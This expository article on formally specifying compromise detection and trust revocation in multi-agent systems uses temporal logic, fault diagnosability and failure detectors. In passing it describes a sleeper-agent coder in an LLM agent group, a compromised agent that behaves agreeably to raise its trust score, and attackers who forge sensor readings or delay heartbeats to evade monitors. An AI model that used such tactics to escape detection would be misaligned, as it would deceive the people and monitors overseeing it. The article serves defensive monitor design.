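# Formal specification of compromise detection and trust revocation in multi-agent systems

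## What the requirement says and how temporal logic states it

A multi-agent system is a collection of programs, machines or people ("agents") that each act on their own information and coordinate by exchanging messages. Examples include the servers of a distributed database and a group of language-model assistants that hand tasks to one another. Because the agents act on each other's output, one that an attacker has taken over, or that has begun to deviate on its own, can do harm through all the others. A common safety requirement is therefore that if an agent becomes compromised, the others should notice and then stop relying on it.

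Formal specification means writing such a requirement as a formula in a logic. A mathematical proof or a model checker (a program that searches through a design's possible behaviours) can then show whether the design meets the requirement. Requirements about order and time are usually written in temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying programs.

The English sentence leaves several points open: how soon the compromise must be noticed, whether every agent or only the one that noticed must stop relying on the compromised agent, whether they may ever start again, and how to handle false alarms. Someone has to decide each of these points, and mistakes at this stage are common. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and checking language-model agents and concludes that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark,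 between 24.8% and 34.2% of the models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A single benchmark on a planning language is weak evidence at best about temporal logic, but it is a reason to go through the formulas slowly.

### Runs, states and operators

A state consists of the memory of every agent and whatever is true of the environment at one moment, such as which messages are in transit. A run is an infinite sequence of states, one for each step 0, 1, 2 and so on. It represents one complete way the system could behave, and the system is the set of all its possible runs.

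Linear temporal logic (LTL) extends the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→) with operators that describe when conditions hold during a run. The table lists the operators relevant to compromise and trust. The operator O refers to the past, and F≤d sets a deadline; both are common extensions of basic LTL.

| Formula | Reading | True at step m of a run if |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next p | p holds at step m+1 |
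| F p | eventually p | p holds at step m or at some later step |
| G p | always p | p holds at step m and at every later step |
| p W q | p unless q | p holds from step m until q first holds, or forever if q never does |
| O p | once p | p holds at step m or held at some earlier step |
| F≤d p | p within d steps | p holds at one of the steps m, m+1, …, m+d |

Operators can be nested, so G F p means that p holds infinitely often, and F G p means that from some step onwards p always holds. A system satisfies an LTL formula if the formula is true at step 0 of every run.

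Computation tree logic (CTL), which Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced in 1981, treats time as branching, so any state may have several possible futures. Each temporal operator is paired with a quantifier over these futures, either A for "on all paths" or E for "on some path". Randour (2021), in *Formal Methods for System Design*, reads the three most useful combinations, AG p, AF p and EF p, as "invariantly" p, "inevitably" p and "potentially" p, respectively.

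Both logics can express safety properties, which rule out something bad, and liveness properties, which require something good to happen eventually. Könighofer (2025) explains in *Model Checking for CTL* that a finite path to a bad state is enough to refute a safety property, whereas the counterexample to a liveness property is an infinite path on which the good thing never happens. A model checker reports the infinite path as a "lasso", a finite stem followed by a loop that repeats forever. Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "The monitor eventually flags the agent" is a liveness property, so no finite log of a running system can refute it. "The monitor flags the agent within five steps" is a safety property, because if five steps pass without a flag, nothing later can repair the failure. Some writers avoid infinite runs. Dantas and colleagues, for example,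 define an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions and evaluate formulas on finite traces, where "eventually" means "before the plan ends".

### What an agent can know

Whether an agent has been compromised is a separate question from whether anyone can tell. The standard treatment of the second question uses an agent's local state, which is everything the agent has to go on, such as its memory and the messages it has received. Al-Bataineh (2017), in *Epistemic Model Checking of Atomic Commitment Protocols with Byzantine faults*, calls a run together with a step a point, and counts two points as indistinguishable to agent i if i has the same local state at both. Then K_i p, "agent i knows p", is true at a point if p holds at every point that i cannot distinguish from it. This definition of knowledge involves no psychology. Because i can never rule out the actual point, K_i p implies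 that p is true, which is important below.

Distributed knowledge extends the idea to a group G of agents. D_G p is true at a given point if p holds at every point where *all* members of G have the same local states as at the given point. Adding agents to the group can rule out more points, so a group may have distributed knowledge of something that none of its members knows.

Al-Bataineh illustrates both notions with the two-phase commit protocol for databases. A coordinator collects yes-or-no votes from the participants in a transaction and announces "commit" if everyone, including the coordinator, voted yes, and "abort" otherwise. Al-Bataineh lets the coordinator cheat, either by announcing the wrong decision or by sending different decisions to different participants. A participant that voted no and receives "commit" knows that the coordinator is cheating, since an honest one would not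 send that message. But if one participant voted no and receives "abort", while another voted yes and receives "commit", neither knows that the coordinator is cheating, because an honest one could have sent either message. The two messages contradict each other, so the pair has distributed knowledge of the cheating, which becomes ordinary knowledge only when they compare messages. The protocol lets them do this with "traps", runs that the participants open up to inspect one another's votes and decisions.

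Traps do not catch everything. If all participants vote yes and the coordinator sends them all the same wrong decision, they cannot detect the error even by pooling their information, because only the coordinator has seen its own vote. The model checker found this counterexample with synchronous communication and no lost messages, so the network is not the cause.

### The requirement in four formulas

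The requirement uses four predicates. comp(a) means that agent a no longer follows its assigned behaviour, whatever the cause. det(i,a) becomes true when agent or monitor i reaches the verdict that a is compromised, and stays true while that verdict stands. trust(j,a) means that agent j is currently permitted or disposed to rely on a. rely(j,a) means that j is relying on a, by acting on its output or giving it a task.

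comp(a) and trust(j,a) can both be true, so a high trust score doesn't show that nothing is wrong. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) analyses a stealthy compromise in which the agent behaves so agreeably that trust based on its behaviour rises towards the maximum, even though another layer on which trustworthiness depends has already collapsed. An access rule based only on behaviour then gives the attacker more access the longer the deception lasts.

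With the predicates in place, the requirement becomes:

- Completeness: G(comp(a) → F det(i,a)). Every compromise eventually leads to a verdict.
- Accuracy: G(det(i,a) → O comp(a)). Nobody reaches a verdict against an agent that has never been compromised.
- Revocation: G(det(i,a) → F G ¬trust(j,a)), for every agent j that might rely on a. After a verdict, trust eventually ends for good.
- The gate: G(rely(j,a) → trust(j,a)). Nobody relies on an agent without current permission.

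Accuracy uses O ("once") because a verdict may arrive after the attacker has left. The English sentence omits accuracy, but without it a useless system can satisfy the other formulas. Suppose a system flags every agent at step 0, never lifts a flag, and never lets any agent trust or rely on another. Completeness holds because every agent is always flagged. Revocation holds because there is never any trust, and the gate holds because there is never any reliance. Only accuracy fails, at step 0, for every agent that is not compromised at that step.

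Even with a perfectly accurate detector, a system could satisfy all four formulas by never trusting anyone. Al-Bataineh encountered a version of this problem. His participants follow the coordinator's decision unless they know that the coordinator is cheating. If they followed it only when they knew that the coordinator was *not* cheating, they would never commit any transaction, because they would need to know the coordinator's private vote. A fifth formula, trust(j,a) W det(i,a), rules out a system that never trusts anyone by requiring j to trust a from the start unless and until a verdict arrives. This formula must be paired with accuracy, because a system that flags everyone at step 0 also satisfies it.

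Completeness and accuracy also trade off against each other. If a monitor reaches its verdict only when it knows, in the strict sense, that a is compromised, the verdict is always accurate, because knowledge implies truth. Completeness then becomes G(comp(a) → F K_i comp(a)), and the coordinator with the hidden vote is a counterexample. A detector that also fires on suspicion can catch more compromises but will sometimes be wrong, and specifying a detector with an error rate requires probabilistic versions of both formulas.

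The form of revocation above is permanent, which is too strong where repair is possible. A weaker form replaces F G ¬trust(j,a) with F(¬trust(j,a) W cleared(a)), where cleared(a) marks the step at which a passes a new check. This is meant to require that j eventually stop trusting a and not resume unless a passes. But W is satisfied at once if its right-hand side already holds, so a system also complies if j trusts a throughout and a happens to pass a check later. Writing F(¬trust(j,a) ∧ (¬trust(j,a) W cleared(a))) forces at least one step of distrust. Readmission also weakens accuracy. O comp(a) stays true forever after a first compromise, so a false alarm about an agent that has since recovered no longer violates anything. To rule out such false alarms, accuracy would have to require a compromise since the last clearance.

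The specification must also settle whether *a* names an individual program or a role. *DynaTrust* (2026), a defence for groups of language-model agents, includes a 100-turn case study in which the coder is a sleeper agent, one that behaves normally until something triggers it. At turn 69 the agent's trust score fell to 0.226, below the threshold of 0.3. The system replaced it with a clean copy, whose score stayed at about 0.95 over turns 70 to 72. If *a* names the program, the log satisfies the strong formula, because trust in the original was permanently revoked and the copy is a new agent. If *a* names the role, the log violates the formula, because trust in the coder returned almost at once.

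The gate has its own line because revocation changes only a permission, and that change has no effect unless something checks the permission before each act of reliance. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) documents this gap for facts rather than agents. In its tests of five major agent-memory systems, which store information for a language-model agent to retrieve later, none enforced revocation in every case. Ordinary retrieval still returned policies marked as revoked, and agents acted on them even where the prompt expressly prohibited it. The paper proposes a gate of this kind as the remedy, in the form of a guard between agent and store that withholds revoked facts at retrieval.

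Revocation and the gate can be checked against the defending agents' own programs and messages, because their formulas mention only those agents' verdicts, permissions and actions. Completeness and accuracy cannot be checked this way, because they mention comp(a), a fact about the world. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) make the same distinction for search-and-rescue robots, satellites and cruise control in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*. Instead of G ¬bad, which means that nothing bad ever happens, they verify that the agent always believes that nothing bad happens, and they state explicitly that this guarantee covers the system's decisions but not its external effects. Similarly, a proof of revocation establishes only that the other agents drop an agent once a monitor has flagged it, whether or not the flag was right.

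### One run, step by step

An invented example shows how the formulas differ. A planner P and a payments agent C both use the output of an agent B, and a monitor M watches B. An attacker takes over B at step 3, and M flags B at step 7. P withdraws its trust in B at step 8. C acts on B's output once more at step 9 and withdraws its trust at step 10.

| Step | comp(B) | det(M,B) | trust(P,B) | trust(C,B) | rely(C,B) |
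|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| 3–6 | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| 7 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 8 | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| 9 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 10 onwards | yes | yes | no | no | no |

Completeness holds because a verdict follows every step at which B is compromised. It also holds with a five-step deadline, G(comp(B) → F≤5 det(M,B)), because the window runs from step 3 to step 8 and the verdict comes at step 7. With a three-step deadline (F≤3), the window closes at step 6 and the formula fails. Accuracy holds because the compromise comes before the verdict. Revocation holds for P from step 8 and for C from step 10.

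The gate also holds, even though at step 9 C acts on the output of B, which M flagged two steps earlier. C still has permission to rely on B, and the gate checks only permission. A stronger formula, "no reliance after detection", or G(det(M,B) → ¬rely(C,B)), catches the problem because it fails at step 9.

Measured in steps, the detection delay is 4 (from 3 to 7), the revocation delay is 3 (from 7 to 10, when the last relying agent stops trusting B), and the exposure window is 7. A faster detector would have shortened the detection delay and the exposure window, but not the revocation delay. If C makes a payment at step 9, the loss occurs during the revocation delay, after M has detected the compromise. A designer can exclude such losses by making C consult M and wait for the reply before every act of reliance, which adds time to every transaction. Alternatively, the specification can allow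 a short delay and set a limit on it. On this run G(det(M,B) → F≤3 G ¬trust(C,B)) holds, but it fails with a 2 in place of the 3. Without a deadline, the formula would hold even if C kept trusting B until step ten million.

### Two readings of permanent distrust

"Trust eventually ends for good" has two natural translations, F G ¬trust in LTL and AF AG ¬trust in CTL. They are not equivalent, although the CTL formula looks like the LTL formula with path quantifiers added. Könighofer and Randour both show the difference with a standard three-state teaching example, restated below with trust as the proposition.

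In the starting state s0, nobody trusts the agent. The system may stay in s0 or move to s1, where somebody trusts the agent. From s1 the system must move to s2, where nobody trusts the agent, and it then stays in s2 forever.

Every run satisfies F G ¬trust, because the system either stays in s0 forever, where trust never occurs, or eventually leaves, passes through s1 once, and then stays in s2. The stronger CTL formula AF AG ¬trust requires every path to reach a state from which trust is unreachable. The run that stays in s0 forever never reaches such a state, because the system could move to s1 at any step. AG ¬trust is therefore false at every state of this run, so AF AG ¬trust is false of the system.

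If s1 represents an old credential that some agent could still accept once, the system satisfies the LTL formula, because every run ends in lasting distrust, although the one lapse may come arbitrarily late. The system doesn't satisfy the CTL formula, AF AG ¬trust, until someone destroys the credential, because that formula requires every path to reach a point after which trust can never return. A team that revokes trust by deleting keys probably means the CTL formula, but it is the wrong formula for a team that wants to keep readmission possible.

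Readmission itself is easier to express in branching time. AG(¬trust → EF trust) requires that from every state of distrust at least one path leads back to trust, without requiring that the system ever takes it. An LTL formula describes single runs, so it cannot state that a return to trust is possible when the run never makes it. The two versions of permanent distrust also have no equivalents in each other's logic. *Towards realistic large random models of labeled transition systems* (2026) restates the known result that no LTL formula is equivalent to AF AG a and no CTL formula to F G a. Checking time hardly affects the choice. For CTL it is proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula. For LTL, as Könighofer notes, it grows exponentially with the formula's length, but these formulas are short enough to keep the exponent small.

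### What a proof has to assume

No real system satisfies these formulas unconditionally. Any proof that a system satisfies them depends on assumptions about observability, communication and trusted components.

Observability concerns what evidence reaches a monitor. The coordinator's hidden vote never does. Less obviously, the choice of what to log can also hide evidence. In an example from *Agents as Software* (2026), an agent must answer emails from a certain sender, and the log records only the reading and sending of email. If the agent reads a message, leaks a password and then replies, the log shows no violation. It also matters where the log places an event. In another of the paper's examples, an agent acquires a resource and delegates work on it to a sub-agent, under the rule that nobody may acquire a resource twice without a release in between. The same events satisfy the rule if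 the log places the agent's release before the sub-agent starts, but violate it if the log places the release after the sub-agent finishes. A completeness proof must therefore assume that a compromise leaves some mark in what the monitor records.

Guaranteeing revocation requires assumptions about communication. If the network may lose every message from M to C, there is a run in which C never learns of the verdict and trusts B forever, which refutes the formula. The usual remedy is a fairness assumption, which excludes such runs. University of Edinburgh lecture notes on temporal logic give the general pattern, which is to prove Fair ⇒ φ in place of φ. For two processes, Fair might be (G F taken₁) ∧ (G F taken₂), meaning that each process takes a step infinitely often. For revocation, the premise would be that a notice M sends infinitely often eventually arrives, or G F sent → G F delivered.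 This assumption is natural for a busy scheduler or a noisy line, but much less so when the compromised agent itself relays the messages, because an attacker may then be able to keep the system in the runs that the premise excludes. Fairness also sets no deadlines, so any formula with F≤d needs a bound on delivery time.

A proof also assumes that certain components are sound, and in the worked run everything depends on M. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) states all three kinds of premise for a single protocol, in which an auditor verifies the traces that agents leave as they pass a task along. Malicious agents may withhold their traces or submit incomplete ones, so the auditor cannot count on seeing every message. The protocol assumes that messages between honest agents arrive unaltered, with a known bound on clock differences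 and delay combined. It also assumes that the auditor is trustworthy, users are honest, each public key belongs to the agent named on it, and malicious agents do not collude. The four formulas do not test the premises about the auditor and the keys. Adding comp(M) and a second monitor to watch M would require the same premise about the second monitor.

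## Fault alarms on spacecraft: when a hidden fault can be detected

For machines of known design, control engineers can use a program to check whether a compromise would leave a visible mark, instead of assuming that it would. Spacecraft are a typical case because their faults are often hidden. No sensor detects that a valve has stuck, so the on-board software has to infer it from commands, flows and voltages. In 1995 Meera Sampath and co-authors defined when such an inference is possible and called this property diagnosability.

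The setting is a discrete-event system, which moves from state to state through events. Some events are observable, such as commands and sensor readings, but the fault is not. The fault is diagnosable if there is a number d such that, whenever at least d events have followed the fault, no fault-free run could have produced the observations so far. The same d must work for every run and every continuation. A single continuation that looks fault-free forever therefore makes the fault undiagnosable, however unlikely that continuation is.

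### The two-copy test

Checking the definition directly would mean comparing infinitely many pairs of runs. The usual shortcut, which Rintanen and Grastien credit to Jiang and co-authors, is the twin plant, two copies of the machine that must produce the same observations at all times. Each path through the twin plant is a pair of runs that an observer cannot tell apart. *Formal Verification of Diagnosability via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pecheur and Cavada, 2003) calls such a pair critical if the runs differ in a way the observer needs to detect, and proves that a condition is diagnosable exactly when no critical pair exists. If any finite delay in detecting a fault is acceptable, a critical pair must go on forever. A finite machine has finitely many pairs of states, so an endless pair of runs must eventually repeat one, and a model checker can search for the loop.

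A hypothetical fuel valve with five states illustrates the test. The valve can become permanently stuck while closed. If a stuck valve receives an open command, it enters the "blocked" state.

| State | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| closed | open command | opening |
| opening | fuel flows | open |
| open | close command | closed |
| closed | valve sticks (hidden) | stuck |
| stuck | open command | blocked |
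| blocked | close command | stuck |

Suppose first that the valve has no flow sensor, so the monitor observes only the commands. Both copies start in "closed", and the valve in the first copy sticks, which gives the pair (stuck, closed). An open command takes the pair to (blocked, opening). Fuel then flows in the second copy, which the monitor cannot observe, and the pair becomes (blocked, open). A close command returns the pair to (stuck, closed). The faulty copy and the healthy copy can repeat this loop forever with identical commands, so the fault is not diagnosable.

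With a flow sensor added, the stuck copy at (blocked, opening) can only accept a close command, and the healthy copy can only produce a flow reading. The copies share no event, so the pair ends there and no loop exists. The fault is diagnosable with d = 2, because an open command followed by a close command with no flow reading in between cannot come from a working valve.

The sensor does not make the fault diagnosable if the controller may also wait. Suppose each wait is a visible clock tick that leaves "closed" and "stuck" unchanged. The pair (stuck, closed) can then repeat on ticks forever, so the fault is undiagnosable again. Cimatti and colleagues make the same point about a real design in which a small solenoid valve drives a larger pneumatic one. If the pneumatic valve sticks, nobody can notice until the controller operates the solenoid.

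One remedy is to change the controller so that it never waits more than n ticks in a row, which makes the fault diagnosable with d = n + 2. In *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems*, Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis (1998) argue for designing the controller and the diagnostic system together, because engineers who build them separately may lose diagnosability without noticing. The other remedy is to assume fairness, for instance that the controller issues an open command infinitely often. Every fault is then eventually detected, but no single d works for all runs, so Sampath's property still fails and only a weaker one holds.

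Fairness also complicates the test. Suppose the fairness premise covers only working valves, so the controller may leave a stuck valve alone forever. If the valve sticks and the controller then waits forever, an accurate alarm can never sound, because after any number of ticks the run so far still matches a healthy run in which the controller is about to use the valve. Yet no single healthy run matches the faulty one forever, because in every healthy run the controller eventually stops waiting. A search for one endless matching pair therefore finds nothing and wrongly passes the machine. *Searching for Ribbon-Shaped Paths in Fair Transition Systems* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2022) observes that a counterexample may consist of infinitely many indistinguishable runs, and *Diagnosability of fair transition systems* (Bittner, Bozzano and colleagues) generalises the twin plant to find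 such counterexamples.

Testing whether a fault can be detected takes less computation than building the detector. Sampath's original method constructs a diagnoser, a machine that tracks every state the system could be in, and the diagnoser can grow exponentially with the size of the system. According to *A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems* (2021), later methods run the test in polynomial time, but many published tests still assume that the system never halts and never runs forever on hidden events alone. A compromised agent that goes silent can violate both assumptions.

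### Alarms with a stated delay

Diagnosability concerns the machine and its sensors. The alarm also needs a specification, and *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015) provides a language for writing one. The designer names a hidden condition β, such as "generator 1 is off", and an alarm A, then chooses how the two relate in time. Conversations with industrial experts led Bozzano and colleagues to three patterns for this relation, each with an accuracy requirement (which they call correctness) and a completeness requirement.

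| Pattern | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact delay d | G(A → Y^d β) | G(β → X^d A) |
| Bounded delay d | G(A → O≤d β) | G(β → F≤d A) |
| Finite delay | G(A → O β) | G(β → F A) |

Y^d β means that β held exactly d steps ago, X^d A means that A will hold exactly d steps from now, and O≤d β means that β held at some point in the last d steps, including the present one. The alarm component runs asynchronously, taking a step only when something observable happens, so A in these formulas stands for "the alarm is on at a moment of observation".

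If comp(a) replaces β and det(i,a) replaces A, the finite-delay row becomes the accuracy and completeness pair of the general requirement. The bounded pattern is stricter in both columns because the alarm must sound within d steps, and an alarm about a condition that ended more than d steps ago counts as false. The second restriction also excludes some stale accusations against an agent that has recovered.

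Bozzano and colleagues choose the delay based on the alarm's purpose. In their running example, two generators charge two batteries, which power two sensors. They assume that a battery holds at most ten time units of charge, so an alarm about a failed generator must sound within ten steps for switching to the other battery to help. Where no automatic recovery exists, a deadline may be pointless, and a finite-delay alarm is enough to keep a record. By the same reasoning, the delay d for trust should depend on how long other agents can rely on a compromised one before the damage is beyond repair.

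Whether a pattern is achievable depends on knowledge, meaning what holds in every run with the same observations. For the finite pattern, the condition is G(β → F K O β), which means that whenever the fault occurs, the observations will eventually be enough to establish that it has occurred. The formula does not mention the alarm. Raimondi, Pecheur and Lomuscio (2005), in *Applications of model checking for multi-agent systems*, had already characterised diagnosability by what agents know, and tried this on models from Livingstone, a diagnosis system that NASA's Ames Research Center developed.

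Maximality also requires the alarm to sound whenever the observations suffice for knowledge, or G(K O β → A) for the finite pattern. Bozzano and colleagues also prove that every accurate alarm sounds only when the observations suffice. An alarm that is both accurate and maximal is therefore on at exactly the observations where K O β holds, and no other accurate alarm sounds earlier. In the finite pattern it also never switches off, because the component retains all its observations and a past fault remains a past fault. A system with readmission would need a different β.

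The proof that diagnosability is necessary is short. Suppose a critical pair exists and some alarm component watches both runs. The component is deterministic and receives the same observations in both, so it gives the same output. Sounding the alarm would be false in the healthy run, and staying silent would miss the fault in the other. Neither extra computing power nor randomness helps, since a randomized component would sound the alarm with equal probability in both runs. Completeness is thus a property of the machine and its sensors together, and no detector can make up for missing observations. Adding a sensor can help, as can a controller that exercises the part in question. *Symbolic Synthesis of Observability Requirements for Diagnosability* (Bittner, Bozzano and colleagues, 2012) presents an automated way to compute which observations a design needs for its faults to become diagnosable.

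Many designs still fail the full test. Bozzano and colleagues give the example of a burnt-out light bulb, which nobody can detect until someone tries to switch it on. They therefore define trace diagnosability for a single occurrence of a fault in a single run, and weaken completeness to require an alarm only if the fault occurs and the observations eventually suffice to establish that it did. In the battery example, a leak is diagnosable only in some runs. In one such run, the system stops drawing on a charged battery and the battery drains anyway, but a component without memory would miss even that. Sensor faults are harder to diagnose because the monitor can observe only whether the two sensors agree. If at most one of them has failed, the monitor can never identify which.

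If the machine has no useful sensors, an alarm that never sounds satisfies the weakened formula, because the observations never suffice to detect a fault. A designer who uses the formula should also ask which faults remain undetectable, and in which runs.

### The Trace Gas Orbiter

Bozzano and colleagues generate the alarm component automatically from such a specification. The component computes the set of states compatible with the observations so far, updates it at each new observation, and switches the alarm on when the fault has occurred in every state of the set. For the valve with a flow sensor and no waiting, the set before the first command is {closed, stuck}, because the valve may have stuck unseen. An open command changes the set to {opening, blocked}. If a flow reading follows, only "open" remains and the valve is certainly working, but if a close command follows instead, only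 "stuck" remains and the alarm switches on. While the set contains states both with and without the fault, the component can report that the valve's condition is uncertain. Bozzano and colleagues prove that components built this way are accurate and maximal, and complete wherever the faults are diagnosable.

Two projects funded by the European Space Agency tested the method in industry. In the first, AUTOGEF, Thales Alenia Space applied it to a case study based on the ExoMars Trace Gas Orbiter, a Mars spacecraft. The engineers modelled normal and faulty behaviour, tied the alarms to mission phases, and specified finite-delay, maximal alarms under trace diagnosability. The model had 11 components, 10 faults and 90 bits of variables, which allows up to 2^90 (about 10^27) combinations of values. The generated component had 754 states, and a model checker confirmed that it was correct. The second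 project, FAME, reworked the case with continuous time and sensors that the component reads at regular intervals. It focused on one feared event, the loss of the spacecraft's attitude (its orientation in space), with three faults in each of two redundant inertial units. The component generated in this project had 2,413 states.

These results are good evidence that the method can handle a model of industrial size. They are much weaker evidence about detection in practice, since the paper reports no use in flight and no measured delays. A finite-delay alarm about lost attitude may come too late. Most of the modelled faults in AUTOGEF were not diagnosable in every run, so the specification could be met only under the weaker notion of diagnosability. For those faults, the guarantee is only that the alarm sounds when the observations are enough to show that the fault occurred. The results also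 depend on the model, and Cimatti and colleagues say they do not address whether it matches the physical machine.

### When the fault is an attacker

Unlike a stuck valve, an attacker can choose a run that looks normal. Full diagnosability still applies because its definition covers every continuation after the fault. It makes no difference whether chance or an opponent picks the continuation, provided that the model contains everything the opponent can do. A stuck valve has few possible behaviours, but the model of a compromised program must usually include everything the program's permissions allow.

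The weaker guarantees do not hold against an attacker. Trace diagnosability guarantees an alarm only in runs that reveal the fault, so an attacker who can choose the run will choose one that does not reveal it. For most of the faults in the orbiter study, the model contains such a run. Relying on a fairness assumption is no safer if the attacker can keep the controller waiting.

Several researchers have nevertheless applied the method to attacks. *Detection and Mitigation of Classes of Attacks in Supervisory Control Systems* (2018) considers an attacker who alters commands on their way to the machine, and treats the altered commands as the faults to diagnose. The aim is to keep the machine out of unsafe states, so eventual detection is not enough. The defence fails if the machine can become unsafe while the diagnoser is still uncertain, if the alarm sounds only when the machine enters an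 unsafe state, or if the alarm sounds earlier but the machine can still reach an unsafe state through steps the controller cannot prevent. The last case corresponds to a long revocation delay.

An attacker who can reach the sensors is a more serious problem. If the attacker can forge a flow reading when the valve is blocked, the pair (blocked, opening) in the two-copy test no longer ends, because both copies can produce the reading, one forged and one real. The pair moves on to (blocked, open) and then back to (stuck, closed), which is the same loop as in the valve without a flow sensor. If the attacker can also delete readings, the sensor may be worse than none. Deleting the flow reading of a working valve leaves an open command and a close command with nothing in between, which is the pattern that was supposed to prove a fault. A monitor that relies on this pattern will then report a fault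 in a healthy valve.

The damage a sensor attack does depends on whether the observer knows such attacks are possible. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Opacity of Discrete Event Systems under Sensor Attacks*, study this through opacity, which holds when an observer cannot tell secret runs from ordinary ones. Fault diagnosis requires the opposite. In their five-state example, the run a, f is secret and the run a, b, c is ordinary. The observer cannot see b, and the attacker can replace the reading c with f. Without attacks, the observer sees "a f" or "a c" and can tell the runs apart, but with attacks, "a f" may come from either run. An observer who knows of the attack must then remain undecided, while one who doesn't takes "a f" as proof of the secret run and is wrong whenever the attacker produced it from a, b, c.

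Zheng and colleagues' definition for the uninformed observer misses this error. It compares the altered observations of secret runs with the *unaltered* observations of ordinary ones, so it tests whether the observer can become certain that a secret run is secret, but not whether the observer can wrongly become certain that an ordinary run is. If the secret is a compromise, the definition checks completeness but not accuracy.

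*A framework for the analysis of supervised discrete event systems under attack* (2020) explains that although some intrusion-detection problems convert directly into fault diagnosis, diagnosis has one player, the diagnoser, while an attack has two with competing goals. The search therefore has to cover the attacker's strategies as well as the machine's runs. *Joint State Estimation Under Attack of Discrete Event Systems* (2019) describes a structure that contains every way an attacker can insert or erase readings without being detected. An operator can use it to work out whether any undetected attack is also harmful. If none is, the system is robust against attacks of that kind. The method needs a finite list of observable events that the attacker might insert or erase, which is short for the valve but not for an agent that communicates in free text.

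## Failure detectors and PeerReview: how machines come to suspect one another

A spacecraft alarm monitors one machine whose behaviour engineers have modelled in advance. Computers in a network have to monitor one another, and each can observe only the messages it receives. When an expected message hasn't arrived, the sender may have stopped, or the message may just be late.

In an asynchronous system, which sets no limit on how long a message or a computing step may take, it is impossible to tell for certain whether a silent machine has crashed or is only slow. Michael Fischer and co-authors showed in 1985 that no deterministic algorithm can therefore guarantee that the machines in such a system agree on a single value (the "consensus" problem) if even one of them may crash. Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), got around this result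 by giving every process, or running program, a source of hints about which processes have crashed and stating exactly how good the hints must be.

### Suspicion as a specification

Each process has a local module, called a failure detector, that lists the processes it currently suspects of having crashed. The list may be wrong, the module may later remove a process from it, and two processes may have different lists. Chandra and Toueg specify a detector only by its completeness and accuracy, without saying how it produces the list. A proof that uses the detector therefore holds for every implementation with those properties.

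In the formulas below, crash(q) becomes true when process q halts, and it stays true because crashed processes never recover in this model. A crash is the mildest form of comp(q). A correct process is one that never crashes, and det(p,q) means that q is on p's list.

| Property | Formula | Holds for |
|---|---|---|
| Strong completeness | G(crash(q) → F G det(p,q)) | every correct p and every q |
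| Strong accuracy | G(¬crash(p) ∧ ¬crash(q) → ¬det(p,q)) | every p and q |
| Weak accuracy | G(¬crash(p) → ¬det(p,q)) | at least one correct q, and every p |
| Eventual strong accuracy | F G ¬det(p,q) | every correct p and q |
| Eventual weak accuracy | F G ¬det(p,q) | at least one correct q, and every correct p |

Strong completeness is stronger than the general completeness formula, G(comp(a) → F det(i,a)), because F G rules out a suspect list on which a dead process's name keeps appearing and disappearing. Both still need an accuracy property. The two eventual grades of accuracy allow false alarms up to some step that nobody can identify, and no finite log can show that either has been violated.

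Chandra and Toueg also define weak completeness, which requires only that *some* correct process eventually suspects each crashed process permanently. A short algorithm turns weak completeness into strong completeness without losing accuracy. Every process keeps broadcasting its list of suspects. A process that receives a list from q adds those suspects to its own list, then removes q, since q has just sent a message. This works because processes in the model can crash but never send false information. A compromised process could keep broadcasting a healthy process's name, and all the others would keep adding it to their lists.

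Weak completeness with eventual weak accuracy, the weakest of the eight possible combinations, is enough to solve consensus if a majority of processes never crash. If the detector fails to meet even this specification, the processes may never reach a decision, but they never make conflicting ones. Detector errors can therefore delay a decision but not violate safety, which is a good property to look for in any system that acts on suspicion.

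### Heartbeats and the timeout that grows

Most implementations rely on timeouts. In Chandra and Toueg's version, every process p keeps a separate timeout for each other process q and runs three tasks side by side:

- At regular intervals, p sends "p is alive" to everyone.
- If q is not on p's list and no "q is alive" has arrived within the timeout, p adds q to the list.
- If "q is alive" arrives while q is on the list, p removes q and lengthens its timeout for q by one tick.

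Completeness needs no assumption about speed, because a crashed process q has sent only finitely many heartbeats. After the last one arrives, p's timeout for q stops growing and eventually runs out. p then keeps q on its list of suspects permanently, since no further heartbeat can arrive to remove it.

Accuracy is harder to guarantee. Suppose p's timeout starts at 4 ticks and grows by one tick after each false suspicion, while the gaps between q's heartbeats are 5, 6, 7, 8 ticks and so on. Every heartbeat arrives, so the usual fairness assumption holds, but each gap is longer than the current timeout. So p keeps suspecting q and retracting the suspicion forever, and F G ¬det(p,q) is false although q never crashed. If instead no gap exceeds 10 ticks from some step onwards, then after that step p cannot suspect q again once the timeout has reached 10.

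Chandra and Toueg generalise the example with a proof by contradiction. If p suspected q infinitely often, the timeout would grow without limit and eventually exceed the true bound, after which p could no longer suspect q. The proof assumes that message delay and the relative speed of processes are bounded from some point on, though nobody needs to know the bounds or when they start to hold.

Each false alarm permanently lengthens the algorithm's timeout, which makes further false alarms less likely but delays the detection of a later crash. No detection deadline fixed in advance is therefore guaranteed to hold. An attacker who controls q could exploit this by sending each heartbeat slightly later than the last.

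How other processes respond to a suspicion is a separate design choice. Chandra and Toueg treat the list of suspects as a hint, so a wrongly suspected process continues to take part and receive every message. They contrast this with Isis, a toolkit for fault-tolerant applications that removes a suspected process from all its groups, in effect forcing it to crash. Because Isis does this to every suspect, its detector never appears to an application to make a mistake. But each false alarm removes a working process, so Isis needs cautious timeouts, which at the time were longer than ten seconds. Agents that revoke trust on suspicion face the same tradeoff between slow detection and the loss of healthy agents.

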